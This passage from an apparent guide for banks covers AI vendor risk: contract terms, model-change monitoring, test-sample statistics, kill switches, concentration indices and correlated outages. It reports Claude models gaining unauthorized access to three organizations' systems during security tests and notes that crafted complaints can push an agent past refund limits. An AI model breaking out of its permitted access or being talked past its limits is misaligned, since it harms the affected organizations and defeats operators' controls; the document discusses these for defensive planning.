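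**Ownership and location.** Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies that are majority-owned from regions it doesn't support, such as China. A revised policy, effective November 12, 2026, excludes people and businesses in unsupported regions as well as overseas companies controlled from them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A European software company could lose access to its model if an investor from one of those regions bought control of it, even if its software and customers stayed the same. The bank should require vendors to give notice before any change of control, and should check the policy itself if it has an office in an unsupported region.

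**Account bans.** Individual users say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. About 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, or roughly one in nine. Most of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers or individuals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a business loses access. Still, a bank shouldn't rely on the ordinary appeals process to get its complaints agent back. It should ask for a named contact, a warning before any non-urgent suspension, and a decision by a person within one business day.

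The software company can promise less than this, because it can't stop the provider from suspending it. It can promise to tell the bank within an hour, to switch to a second model that the bank has already tested, and to charge nothing while the agent is down. The bank's own staff and an exit plan have to cover the rest. The risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards in *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*. For suspension, the exit plan is more important than the contract terms.

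### Buying directly or through a cloud platform

A bank that builds its own agent can choose between the provider's terms and a cloud platform's, and neither is better on every clause. OpenAI gives direct customers six months' notice before retiring a model, while Microsoft's 2025 terms provide 60 days for OpenAI's models. For Claude, the platforms that Anthropic operates, including Microsoft Foundry, follow Anthropic's 60-day notice period, while Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own retirement dates.

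A cloud company is more likely than a model vendor to have an uptime commitment, a choice of region and an addendum for financial firms ready to sign. Its liability cap may also be much higher if it is based on all the customer's spending. If the bank spends $5 million a year on cloud services and $24,000 on the model, that cap would be about 200 times larger than one based on the model alone. But on Bedrock, customers accept Anthropic's terms for Claude, so the cloud company's cap might not apply to the model. The bank's lawyers should check which company's terms govern a claim about the model before they compare the caps.

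Buying through a cloud company doesn't protect a customer from a government order or from Anthropic's mandatory data retention on its newest models, and it might delay recovery. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 through its own interface and other platforms it controls, so customers elsewhere had to check with their cloud company.

A bank that already has a well-negotiated cloud contract will usually find it easier to add a model to that contract. A bank without one may do better to buy directly from whichever provider offers the longer notice period, and focus its negotiations on the liability cap and the right to leave.

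## Monitoring a model and its agents after signing

A contract can require a software company to tell a bank about a new model version, but the bank still has to find out whether that version handles complaints as well as the old one. Many firms review their vendors with a yearly questionnaire. That suits a payroll company, whose finances and security usually change slowly, but a model vendor's answers may describe a version it replaced months ago.

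Suppose the software company returns a reassuring questionnaire on January 5 and switches models two weeks later. Each month, the new model grants 2,000 unjustified refunds, which cost the bank $120,000. If the bank relied on questionnaires alone, it would lose about $1.4 million before the next one was due. The finance department would probably notice the extra refunds sooner. It would be much less likely to notice that the agent was wrongly rejecting valid complaints, because those rejections save the bank money.

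Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, recommends in its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) retesting a fraud detection model when its detection rate falls rather than on a fixed schedule, because criminals adapt to the model within months. A complaints agent faces a milder version of this problem, since customers will learn which phrases get them a refund and tell each other.

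The Federal Reserve's guidance on statistical models also describes ongoing monitoring of vendor models as sound practice. But the reasons it lists for monitoring are changes in the bank's own products, clients and markets. It doesn't mention that the vendor might replace the model.

### How a hosted model changes

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Any program that ran the code automatically would have broken, even if the code itself was no worse. The example bank's agent could fail in the same way if a new version wrote "$40 refund" where the payment system expects "40.00".

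A model's behavior can also change while its version name stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in its servers had intermittently made Claude's answers worse since early August. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Specifying an exact, dated version did not protect customers, and Anthropic's own tests missed the problem that users were reporting.

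A model's answers can also depend on which company hosts it. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested companies that rent out access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and compared the answers with those from Meta's original weights. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers followed a measurably different pattern. This can happen when a host compresses a model to save money, for example. Such a difference doesn't prove that the answers are worse, but a deployer should retest a model before moving it to another platform.

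These cases date from 2023 to 2025 and involve models that are now old, but the same causes (a new version, a server fault, a host's shortcut) could affect any hosted model today.

### A fixed set of test cases

The example bank's trial before signing left it with 400 closed complaints and the right decision for each. The bank should use these as a regression test, running them through every new version before it goes live and looking for results that got worse. The software company therefore has to provide access to the new version while the old one is still running.

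Rerunning the 400 cases costs $200 at the bank's price of 50 cents a complaint. If the bank records the correct decision for each case in a form that a computer can compare, such as "refund $40" or "pass to fraud team", staff can check decisions by reading only the cases where the decision changed. They also have to read a sample of the replies, because a correct refund can come with a rude or misleading letter.

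The bank should also run the set against the live agent. Spreading the 400 cases over each week, at about 57 a day, would be better than running them all on Monday morning, which could miss a server fault that lasted from Tuesday to Thursday.

The more cases a test includes, the more the bank can conclude from a clean result. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

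| Random cases with no errors | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Complaints mishandled each month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

The rule applies only when the model makes no errors. With one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the highest plausible error rate after 3,000 cases is 0.16%. The cases must also be random, so only 200 of the bank's 400 count, because it chose the other 200 for their difficulty. Running 300 cases ten times can't replace running 3,000 different cases, because the repeats don't test kinds of complaint that are missing from the 300.

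Comparing two versions takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose the old version mishandles 2% of complaints and the new one 3%, which would mean 400 more mishandled complaints a month. If the bank tests each version on its own separate random sample, the number of cases it needs for each version is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance. With error rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives about 3,800 cases for each version, or 7,600 in total. At ten minutes a case, one person would need about eight months to judge them. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four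 times as many cases.

Using the same cases for both versions needs far fewer, for two reasons. Staff decide the right answer to each complaint only once, which halves the work straight away. The two versions will also tend to fail on the same hard complaints, and a case that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the comparison. The number of cases needed is then roughly:

n = 7.84 × (share of cases where exactly one version errs) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

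Suppose only the new version errs on 1.5% of cases and only the old one errs on 0.5%. Exactly one version then errs on 2% of cases, and the bank needs about 1,570 complaints, which would take about 260 hours to judge. Staff would expect to find about 24 new mistakes and 8 old mistakes that the new version had fixed. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the bank would need about 3,800 complaints, still half of 7,600.

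The bank's 200 random cases are therefore far too few to tell 2% from 3%, but they would probably reveal a big fault, such as unjustified refunds in an extra 5% of cases. The second formula gives a sample size of about 190 if exactly one version errs on 6% of cases. It seems reasonable for the bank to start with the cases it has and add 100 a month from its reviews of live complaints.

A few practical problems can spoil the comparison. A model may decide the same complaint differently on two runs, so the bank should first run the old version twice to see how often its decisions differ. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so one bad result is a reason to look closer but not yet to stop the agent. The software company can see every test complaint that passes through its system and could tune the agent to do well on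 them, perhaps without meaning to. Replacing some of the test complaints every few months reduces this risk. The bank should run the replacements through the current version immediately and keep the answers, because it can't go back to a version the provider has retired.

Sometimes there will be no time to test a new model properly, for instance when a provider suddenly withdraws the old one. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until then. Its guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the advice suits a forced switch well. The example bank could have staff approve every refund for the first week. Checking about 1,400 refunds would take about 230 of the roughly 320 hours its eight reviewers have.

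### Checking live decisions

The bank also has to look at what the agent is doing now, because old complaints can't show how it handles a new kind of fraud or a product the bank launched last month.

The easiest check is to count outcomes. In the example, the agent normally grants about 200 refunds a day on 1,333 complaints. Chance alone would usually move that number by 13 or so in either direction. A fault that adds 67 refunds a day is about five times that variation, so an automatic alert could catch it on the first day without anyone reading a complaint. Real complaints vary more than chance implies, for example after a card outage, so the bank should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. It should also count rejections, cases passed to staff, and customers who complain again about the same thing.

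Counting decisions reveals a fault only if the fault changes the totals. If a new version rejected 50 valid claims a day and granted 50 invalid ones, the totals would look normal, so people have to read some of the decisions. If the bank's contract calls for a monthly review of 500 closed complaints, the reading will take about 83 hours a month. The bank, not the software company, should draw the random sample. Only about 50 of the 500 will be rejections, so it would be sensible to read another 100 rejections and report them separately.

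The bank shouldn't read too much into one month's figure. Five serious errors in 500 complaints is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%, or 130 to 930 customers a month. Three bad months in a row are much better evidence of a problem.

### Records, limits and a way to stop

When a check does find something wrong, the bank needs to know what the agent did, under which version, and to whom. For every action the agent takes, the record should include:

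- the time, the complaint and the customer
- the model version and the version of the software company's instructions
- what the agent looked up, and what the system returned
- what the agent changed or paid, and who approved it, if anyone did

The bank should keep its own copy of the agent's records, since the software company might lose them, go out of business or end up in a dispute with the bank. Once a day, a simple program can match the refunds the agent recorded against the payments that left the bank. A payment with no matching record is a serious warning sign. Some systems also store the model's explanation of its decision, which can help with sorting cases, but investigators shouldn't treat it as proof of why the model made a decision, because a model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer.

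The bank should enforce the agent's limits in its own systems. If the software company's instructions prohibit refunds above $100, the model will usually comply, but a cleverly written complaint may persuade it to exceed the limit. The payment system can prevent this by refusing any refund above $100 from the agent's login, however the complaint is worded. The agent should have its own login, with access to complaints and refunds but not to customers' addresses or bank details. A limit of one automatic refund per customer per month would also stop someone who had found wording that persuades the model from using it every day.

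The bank can raise the limits as evidence builds up. Suppose it lets the agent issue refunds of up to $25 after the agent handles 300 random cases without an error. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, so the bank could lose up to $10,000 a month if every error were a bad refund of the full $25. After 3,000 clean cases, the same calculation with a $100 limit gives a loss of up to $4,000 a month. When the model changes, the agent should go back to the lower limit until it passes the tests again.

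Human approval is a weaker limit than it appears. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents chose automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's answer, as the greatest human risk to AI safety, ahead of three other options. The bank can measure the problem by adding 20 deliberately wrong proposals a month to the reviewers' queue. If they catch only 12, review is removing a little over half of the errors, and the bank needs to slow the reviewers down or give them fewer cases.

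Finally, the bank needs a way to stop the agent without the software company's help. This means disabling the agent's login and holding any refunds that it has approved but the bank hasn't yet paid. The bank should also be able to stop only part of the agent's work, because managers will hesitate to switch everything off if that creates a backlog of 1,100 complaints a day. With separate permissions, they could stop refunds but let the agent keep drafting, or stop it from handling one category of complaint.

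An organization also has to decide before an incident who may use the switch, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern, as Corporate Compliance Insights warns. The example bank could give that authority to the complaints manager on duty and the on-call engineer, and let either act alone at any hour. It should write down a few triggers in advance, such as a refund total above the daily limit or any reply that contains another customer's data. It should then practice using the switch to check that it works.

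For the example bank, the whole routine takes around 110 hours a month, or about two-thirds of one person's job.

| When | Check | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic counts, and matching of refunds to payments | Minutes, unless something looks wrong |
| Daily | About 57 test cases against the live agent | About 10 minutes, if one decision changes |
| Monthly | 500 random complaints and 100 extra rejections | 100 hours |
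| Before each new version | All test cases through both versions | A few hours |
| Every three months | Practice stop, and attempts to break each limit | About a day |

### How prepared banks are

The most quoted figure on this subject, 72%, is badly worded in most places where it appears. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), a June article in American Banker, drew on the Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. Respondents chose one of four answers to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The 72% combines the 37.83% who chose regulatory reporting for AI failures and the 34.35% who chose "model kill-switch protocols". The other two options were compensating customers and preparing for attacks.

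The survey counted people, not banks, and everyone had to name a weakest area, even if their bank was good at all four. So it doesn't show that 72% of banks lack a kill switch, or that the other 28% have one. Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% in its press release as saying that the protocols "aren't in place", which is more than the question asked. Random answers would have put about 50% on any two of the four options, so 72% does suggest that stopping and reporting are common weak points. The company also has a commercial interest in banks feeling unprepared.

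Respondents to the same survey most often named ongoing monitoring and detecting changes in performance as the hardest AI vendor risk to manage (35%), ahead of vendors' lack of transparency (27%).

A survey of 950 business executives by Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, is consistent with this. Banks were more likely than any other industry surveyed to say that their AI controls were untested. According to the firm's *Banking insights* (2026), 18% of banks are fully confident in those controls, while 54% are expanding AI across several functions. Banks might be more candid than other industries because examiners have taught them to look for gaps. US regulators now ask banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to three of the people who spoke to Anand and colleagues.

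### Two incidents in 2026

A model provider's customers may not learn of a security incident until months after it happens. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during security tests. The first case was in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed its test records. It contacted the organizations on July 27, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Its customers learned of the incidents from the public post on July 30, more than three months after the first.

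Crosman (2026), in the trade press article *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, presented this as a warning for banks to remain vigilant. The incident is fairly weak evidence about the complaints agent, since the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to the ones it sells, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behavior. It is more useful as a lesson about limits, because Anthropic and its testing partner both wrongly believed that the models had no internet access. The example bank should therefore try to break its own limits, for example by having the test agent attempt a $101 refund or open an outside website, and check whether the system refuses. It should also ask the software company who reads the agent's records and how often, because a problem can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads them.

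In October, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems through software Anthropic had bought from other companies, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. But they did reach details of about 100 South Korean business accounts, including names, email addresses, usage and spending, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*.

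| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 8 | Cathedral gets into Anthropic's systems |
| October 10 | Anthropic discovers the intrusion and cuts off access |
| October 26 | Cathedral makes it public |
| October 31 | Anthropic reports it to South Korea's data protection regulator |
| November 7 | Anthropic notifies business customers in South Korea and elsewhere |
| November 10 | The regulator opens a formal investigation |

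Anthropic told customers about the intrusion 28 days after discovering it and 12 days after the press reported it. South Korean law generally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator and the people affected, with a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for missing either deadline, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*. Anthropic didn't answer the reporters' questions, and the regulator hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law.

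The home-shopping company CJ OnStyle established that it wasn't affected, but even after the notice, Samsung SDS and LG CNS said they couldn't confirm whether they were, 최 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'*. Samsung SDS supplies Claude to about 70,000 employees across some 20 Samsung companies. Those companies are in much the same position as the example bank, because another company holds the account and would receive any notice.

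The intrusion should lower the bank's opinion of how quickly Anthropic passes on bad news and how well it controls its own suppliers, but it is no reason to change the bank's estimate of the agent's error rate. A clause requiring the software company to report incidents within 24 hours wouldn't have helped much here. If the software company had first heard on November 7, the bank would have heard on November 8. Someone at the bank who followed reports about every provider on its list could have asked the software company on October 27 whether its account was affected, what details the account held, and whether to expect fake emails that appeared to come from Anthropic.

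The bank should also ask which outside business tools hold its account details, and whether the provider's SOC 2 report covers those tools. Nobody has named the software that Cathedral's agents went through, so the bank can't check whether it uses the same products.

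## Measuring concentration risk

A bank that monitors each supplier separately can still miss a weakness that several of them share. On September 15, 2026, a data center's cooling system failed and disabled equipment belonging to Sharetec, which runs account systems for credit unions. The failure affected 23 credit unions in 14 states, and members couldn't check balances or bank online for days, according to Ncontracts. Each credit union could have reviewed Sharetec thoroughly without learning which data center it depended on. Sharetec hadn't named the data center when Ncontracts published its report.

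Concentration risk can arise at three levels. At the first, one firm depends on one supplier, as the example bank does when a single software company handles its 40,000 complaints a month. The bank can see this in its own contracts. At the second, several suppliers depend on the same model or cloud, so a bank that buys from all of them has spread its risk less than it thinks. It can find this out only if it has recorded which companies are behind each product. At the third, a whole sector depends on a few providers. A single bank can't measure this because it doesn't know what its competitors have bought, so the authorities have to measure it.

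### From outsourcing to AI

Regulators worried about sector-wide dependence on suppliers before banks used the cloud. In 2005 the Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors that included the Basel Committee, published nine principles on outsourcing. Under the ninth, regulators should be aware of the risk when many firms' outsourced work is concentrated among a few suppliers.

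Cloud computing made the question more pressing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20, concluded in 2019 that banks' use of the cloud posed no immediate risk to financial stability, but it saw reasons to study it further. The same year, the economists Jon Danielsson and Robert Macrae argued that moving to the cloud could make each bank safer while making it more likely that many banks fail at once. In 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed twelve principles on third-party risk, nine for banks and three for supervisors. Under one of the three, supervisors should look for systemic risk from many banks relying on the same suppliers.

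Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey extended the worry to AI in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They expected financial firms to rely on a few companies for data and models, which could lead the firms to make similar decisions. The FSB listed dependence on concentrated suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in a 2024 report. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, later warned G20 finance ministers in a letter that an incident at any one of a few technology providers could undermine confidence across the system, according to Ncontracts. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, said that the concentration of top AI companies outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks" (PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026)).

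The available market share figures date from 2024 and 2025 and measure different things:

| Market | Estimate | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide | Synergy Research, third quarter of 2025 | 62% (Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13%) |
| Businesses' spending on language models | Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | 88% (Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21%) |
| AI suppliers that UK financial firms named | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey, 2024 | 73% for cloud, 44% for models, 33% for data |

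Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution. The UK survey comes closest to what a financial regulator would ask, but it counts how often firms named each supplier, so a supplier of a trivial tool counts as much as one that runs payments. It also covers every kind of AI, including older statistical models, which may be why its figure for models is so much lower than Menlo's. None of these sources shows how much of the sector's important work would stop if one provider failed.

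The shares also overlap. Google sells both models and cloud services, and Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. A bank that buys its model from one company and its cloud services from another may therefore be less diversified than it appears from its contracts.

### What Article 29 and the New York letter ask

DORA defines ICT concentration risk as a dependence on one or more related critical suppliers whose failure could endanger a firm's critical functions, cause it large losses or threaten the EU's financial stability. According to a recital, lawmakers decided against strict caps on how much a firm may depend on a supplier. Instead, firms have to assess the risk themselves.

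Article 29 requires that assessment before a firm signs a contract that supports a critical or important function. The firm must consider both whether it would be relying on a supplier that is "not easily substitutable" and whether it would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with "closely connected" ones, according to Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022), which reproduces the official text. It must then weigh the benefits and costs of alternatives, such as using a different supplier.

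If the contract allows subcontracting, the firm must also weigh its benefits and risks, especially when a subcontractor is outside the EU. The firm must consider the insolvency law that would apply if the supplier went bankrupt and how quickly the firm could recover its data. If the supplier is outside the EU, the firm must consider whether the supplier complies with EU data protection rules and how well the law is enforced there. It must also assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent proper monitoring (Cyberday's *Article 29*).

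The example bank has already rated the software company behind its complaints agent as hard to replace. Suppose the bank also buys a tool that sorts fraud alerts from a different software company, and both products run on the same model. It's unclear whether the two companies count as closely connected, because they have separate owners and DORA doesn't define the term. The bank would be wise to treat them as closely connected, because a failure of the model would stop both products. The 2025 rules on subcontracting also require it to consider how concentrated its suppliers are.

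The New York State Department of Financial Services asks about shared dependence more directly in its letter of September 10, 2026. Firms should look for any outside service that more than one critical function relies on, such as a cloud company, a software platform or a contractor that runs IT systems, according to *New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments* (2026), a report by the news site FingerLakes1.com. Pape (2026), in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*, notes that the department didn't ask for this in its earlier guidance on vendors. The department also tells firms to work out how an incident at one supplier would spread to their other systems.

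| | DORA, Article 29 | New York letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | EU financial firms | Firms licensed by the department, which leaves out nationally chartered banks |
| When | Before signing | At least once a year, and after a material change |
| Which suppliers | Those supporting critical or important functions | Any that affect the firm's cybersecurity |
| Shared dependence | Several contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers | Several critical functions on one provider, platform or shared service |
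| What to do with the answer | Weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives | Strengthen controls or formally accept the risk |
| Legal force | Binding | Explains a binding regulation and adds no new duties |

The New York timetable suits AI better, because a software company can move its product to another provider's model a month after the bank signs. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) lists frontier AI models among the developments that may require an updated risk assessment. The NYDFS letter is limited because it interprets a cybersecurity regulation, so it mostly concerns keeping systems secure and available. It probably wouldn't cover a model that wrongly rejects complaints at several firms.

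In its October 2025 letter on vendors, the New York Department of Financial Services accepted that a concentrated industry may leave firms little choice of supplier, and advised them to document the risk and add other controls, according to Mondaq's *New York Department of Financial Services Industry Letter*.

### Counting suppliers, models and clouds

Neither text includes a method for measuring a firm's concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to review mergers. It is calculated by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. A bank with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a bank with many small suppliers scores close to zero.

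Suppose the example bank buys five equally important AI products from five software companies. Each company has a 20% share, so the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If four of the products run on the same model and the fifth runs on another, the bank should also calculate the index by model, which gives 80² + 20² = 6,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is five for the software companies and about 1.5 for the models.

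| Products grouped by | Shares | Index | Most that one failure could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Five of 20% | 2,000 | 20% |
| Model | 80% and 20% | 6,800 | 80% |
| Cloud platform, if all five use the same one | 100% | 10,000 | 100% |

The last column is easier to explain to a board than the index, and probably more useful.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, is above 1,800. Menlo Ventures' figures give an index of at least 2,770 for businesses' spending on language models (40² + 27² + 21², before adding the small developers). But the threshold isn't a sensible target for one bank's suppliers. Even five equal suppliers score 2,000, and few banks would want to manage 20 AI vendors just to lower their score.

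The result also depends on how the bank weights each product. Spending is the easiest weight to find but a poor one for AI. The software company pays only $2,000 a month for the model that decides the bank's complaints, so the complaints agent would rank near the bottom by spending. The bank could instead estimate how much staff time it would need if each product stopped. Suppose the complaints agent then gets a weight of 60% and the other four products get 10% each. If the agent is one of the four products that share a model, the index by model is 90² + 10² = 8,200. If it is the product that uses a different model, the index is 60² + 40² = 5,200.

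If some vendors won't name their model, the bank can calculate a range for the index. Suppose two of five equal products use model A, one uses model B, and the vendors of the other two won't name theirs. The index is 2,800 if the two unknown models differ from each other and from A and B, and 6,800 if both are model A. A gap that large is a good reason to press the two vendors for an answer.

The index doesn't measure whether one supplier could do another's work. For example, the bank's meeting summarizer can't take over answering complaints if the tool that does so fails. With more suppliers, something is also broken more often. If five suppliers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, at least one is down about 4.9% of the time, or 430 hours a year. The bank has more small failures but a much smaller chance that everything stops at once, which is usually a good tradeoff as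 long as the failures are independent.

### How often two providers fail together

A bank can keep an activity running by arranging for a second provider to take over when the first fails. A provider that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the second provider is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for about 0.9 hours a year (1% of 1%).

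Real failures are rarely so independent, because providers may share a cloud platform, a network or a supplier of security software. Engineers who study nuclear plants use a simple model for this, in which some fraction of each machine's failures has a cause that also stops the other machines. If p is the share of time that each provider is down and β is the fraction of that downtime with a common cause, the share of time when both are down is roughly:

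βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the common cause takes both providers down for about 8.8 hours a year. Each provider is also down separately for 0.9% of the year, and those outages overlap by chance for about 0.7 hours. In total, both are down at the same time for about 9.5 hours a year.

| Share of each provider's downtime with a common cause | Hours a year when both are down |
|---|---|
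| None | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 44 |
| All of it, the same as having one provider | 88 |

When β is a tenth, a second provider still removes nearly 90% of the downtime, but the bank gets ten times more downtime than it would expect if the providers failed independently. If the common cause affects all three providers, adding the third removes only the 0.7 hours of chance overlap, so it would be better to find out what the first two share.

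A bank can check whether two providers tend to fail together by comparing their published incident histories. If one provider was down for 60 hours last year and another for 50, chance alone would produce an overlap of 60 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours, or about 20 minutes. If the actual overlap was four hours, the two probably share a cause of failure. The bank should compare outages of the specific service it uses, since a provider's chatbot can fail while its API keeps working.

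The length of each outage also matters more than total downtime. The example bank aims to restore complaint handling within 48 hours. Average downtime of 1% over a year could mean 44 outages of two hours each, which would be a nuisance, or one outage of 88 hours, which would be a serious failure.

### What the outage records show

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, has published the broadest recent data. Its analyst Luke Kehoe examined US reports from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026 for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud companies. Users filed 3.72 million problem reports in those 471 days, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Kehoe counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

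The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) attributes Claude's total to its rapid growth.

These figures count complaints, so they depend on how many people use a service as well as how often it fails. The method also makes Claude look worse than it should. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the study. If those were its quietest days, its median for the whole period would be roughly the number of reports on the fortieth quietest of the remaining 275 or so days, a low threshold for a service whose use was growing fast. ChatGPT had a high median from the start, so a day needed many reports to count. It still had four of the five largest spikes, including about 68,000 reports on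 December 2, 2025.

So the study is decent evidence that disruption grew but weak evidence about which provider is more reliable. Another limitation is that the reports come from the public, most of whom use the apps, while the example bank's agent uses an API. The published summaries also don't show how long each problem lasted or whether two services failed in the same hour, which a bank would need to know to estimate β.

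The study provides evidence of a common cause because it includes two cloud failures that affected users of AI services, one at AWS on October 20, 2025, and one at Microsoft Azure nine days later.

On September 3, 2026, three major AI services failed at the same time. The first two times below are from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the time of OpenAI's fault is from ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Duke University's IT department (OIT) posted the two updates in its *AI* (2026). The length of Grok's outage is from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

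| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Several Claude models start returning more errors |
| 13:30 | Grok's website, apps and API fail |
| About 14:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 15:29 | Duke, already reporting OpenAI problems, adds Claude to its notice |
| 16:34 | Duke reports that Claude is working again and OpenAI is recovering |
| About 17:00 | Grok is back |

All three services were therefore failing together for up to an hour and 50 minutes. Some Gemini users also reported problems, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). Deployers can also be slow to notice an outage. Duke added Claude to its notice about two hours after Anthropic's errors began.

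Nobody has published a common cause for the outages, but circumstantial evidence suggests that Claude and Grok may have shared one. They started to fail seven minutes apart. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its outage to Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners" without naming them. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. However, Anthropic also uses computers from several other companies, and neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has said that the lease explains Claude's outage.

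OpenAI's fault began more than an hour later, and the company gave its own explanation. Some users suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. This is unproven, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because a backup may be busiest when many firms need it.

If three providers were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. A joint outage of an hour or more on one morning suggests that independence is a poor assumption. But one event isn't enough to estimate β, and Claude's frequent problems in early 2026 make a coincidence less surprising than it would be at 1% downtime.

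On the morning of June 4, 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed while Gemini mostly kept working (Tech Newsday, *AI meltdown*, 2024). Perplexity offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its outage should probably not count as a third independent failure.

Shared infrastructure is also hard to track because it changes. Elon Musk described the Colossus 1 arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A bank that mapped its providers' data centers in June could easily have an outdated map by December. The bank can reasonably ask each provider every year which outside companies could stop the service, but it shouldn't expect a full answer.

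### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also fail together while both are running normally, by giving the same wrong answer. No status page will report this.

Ordinary programs can fail on the same inputs even when different people write them independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people at two universities each write a program separately from the same specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs. Most versions failed very rarely. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than chance would explain, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

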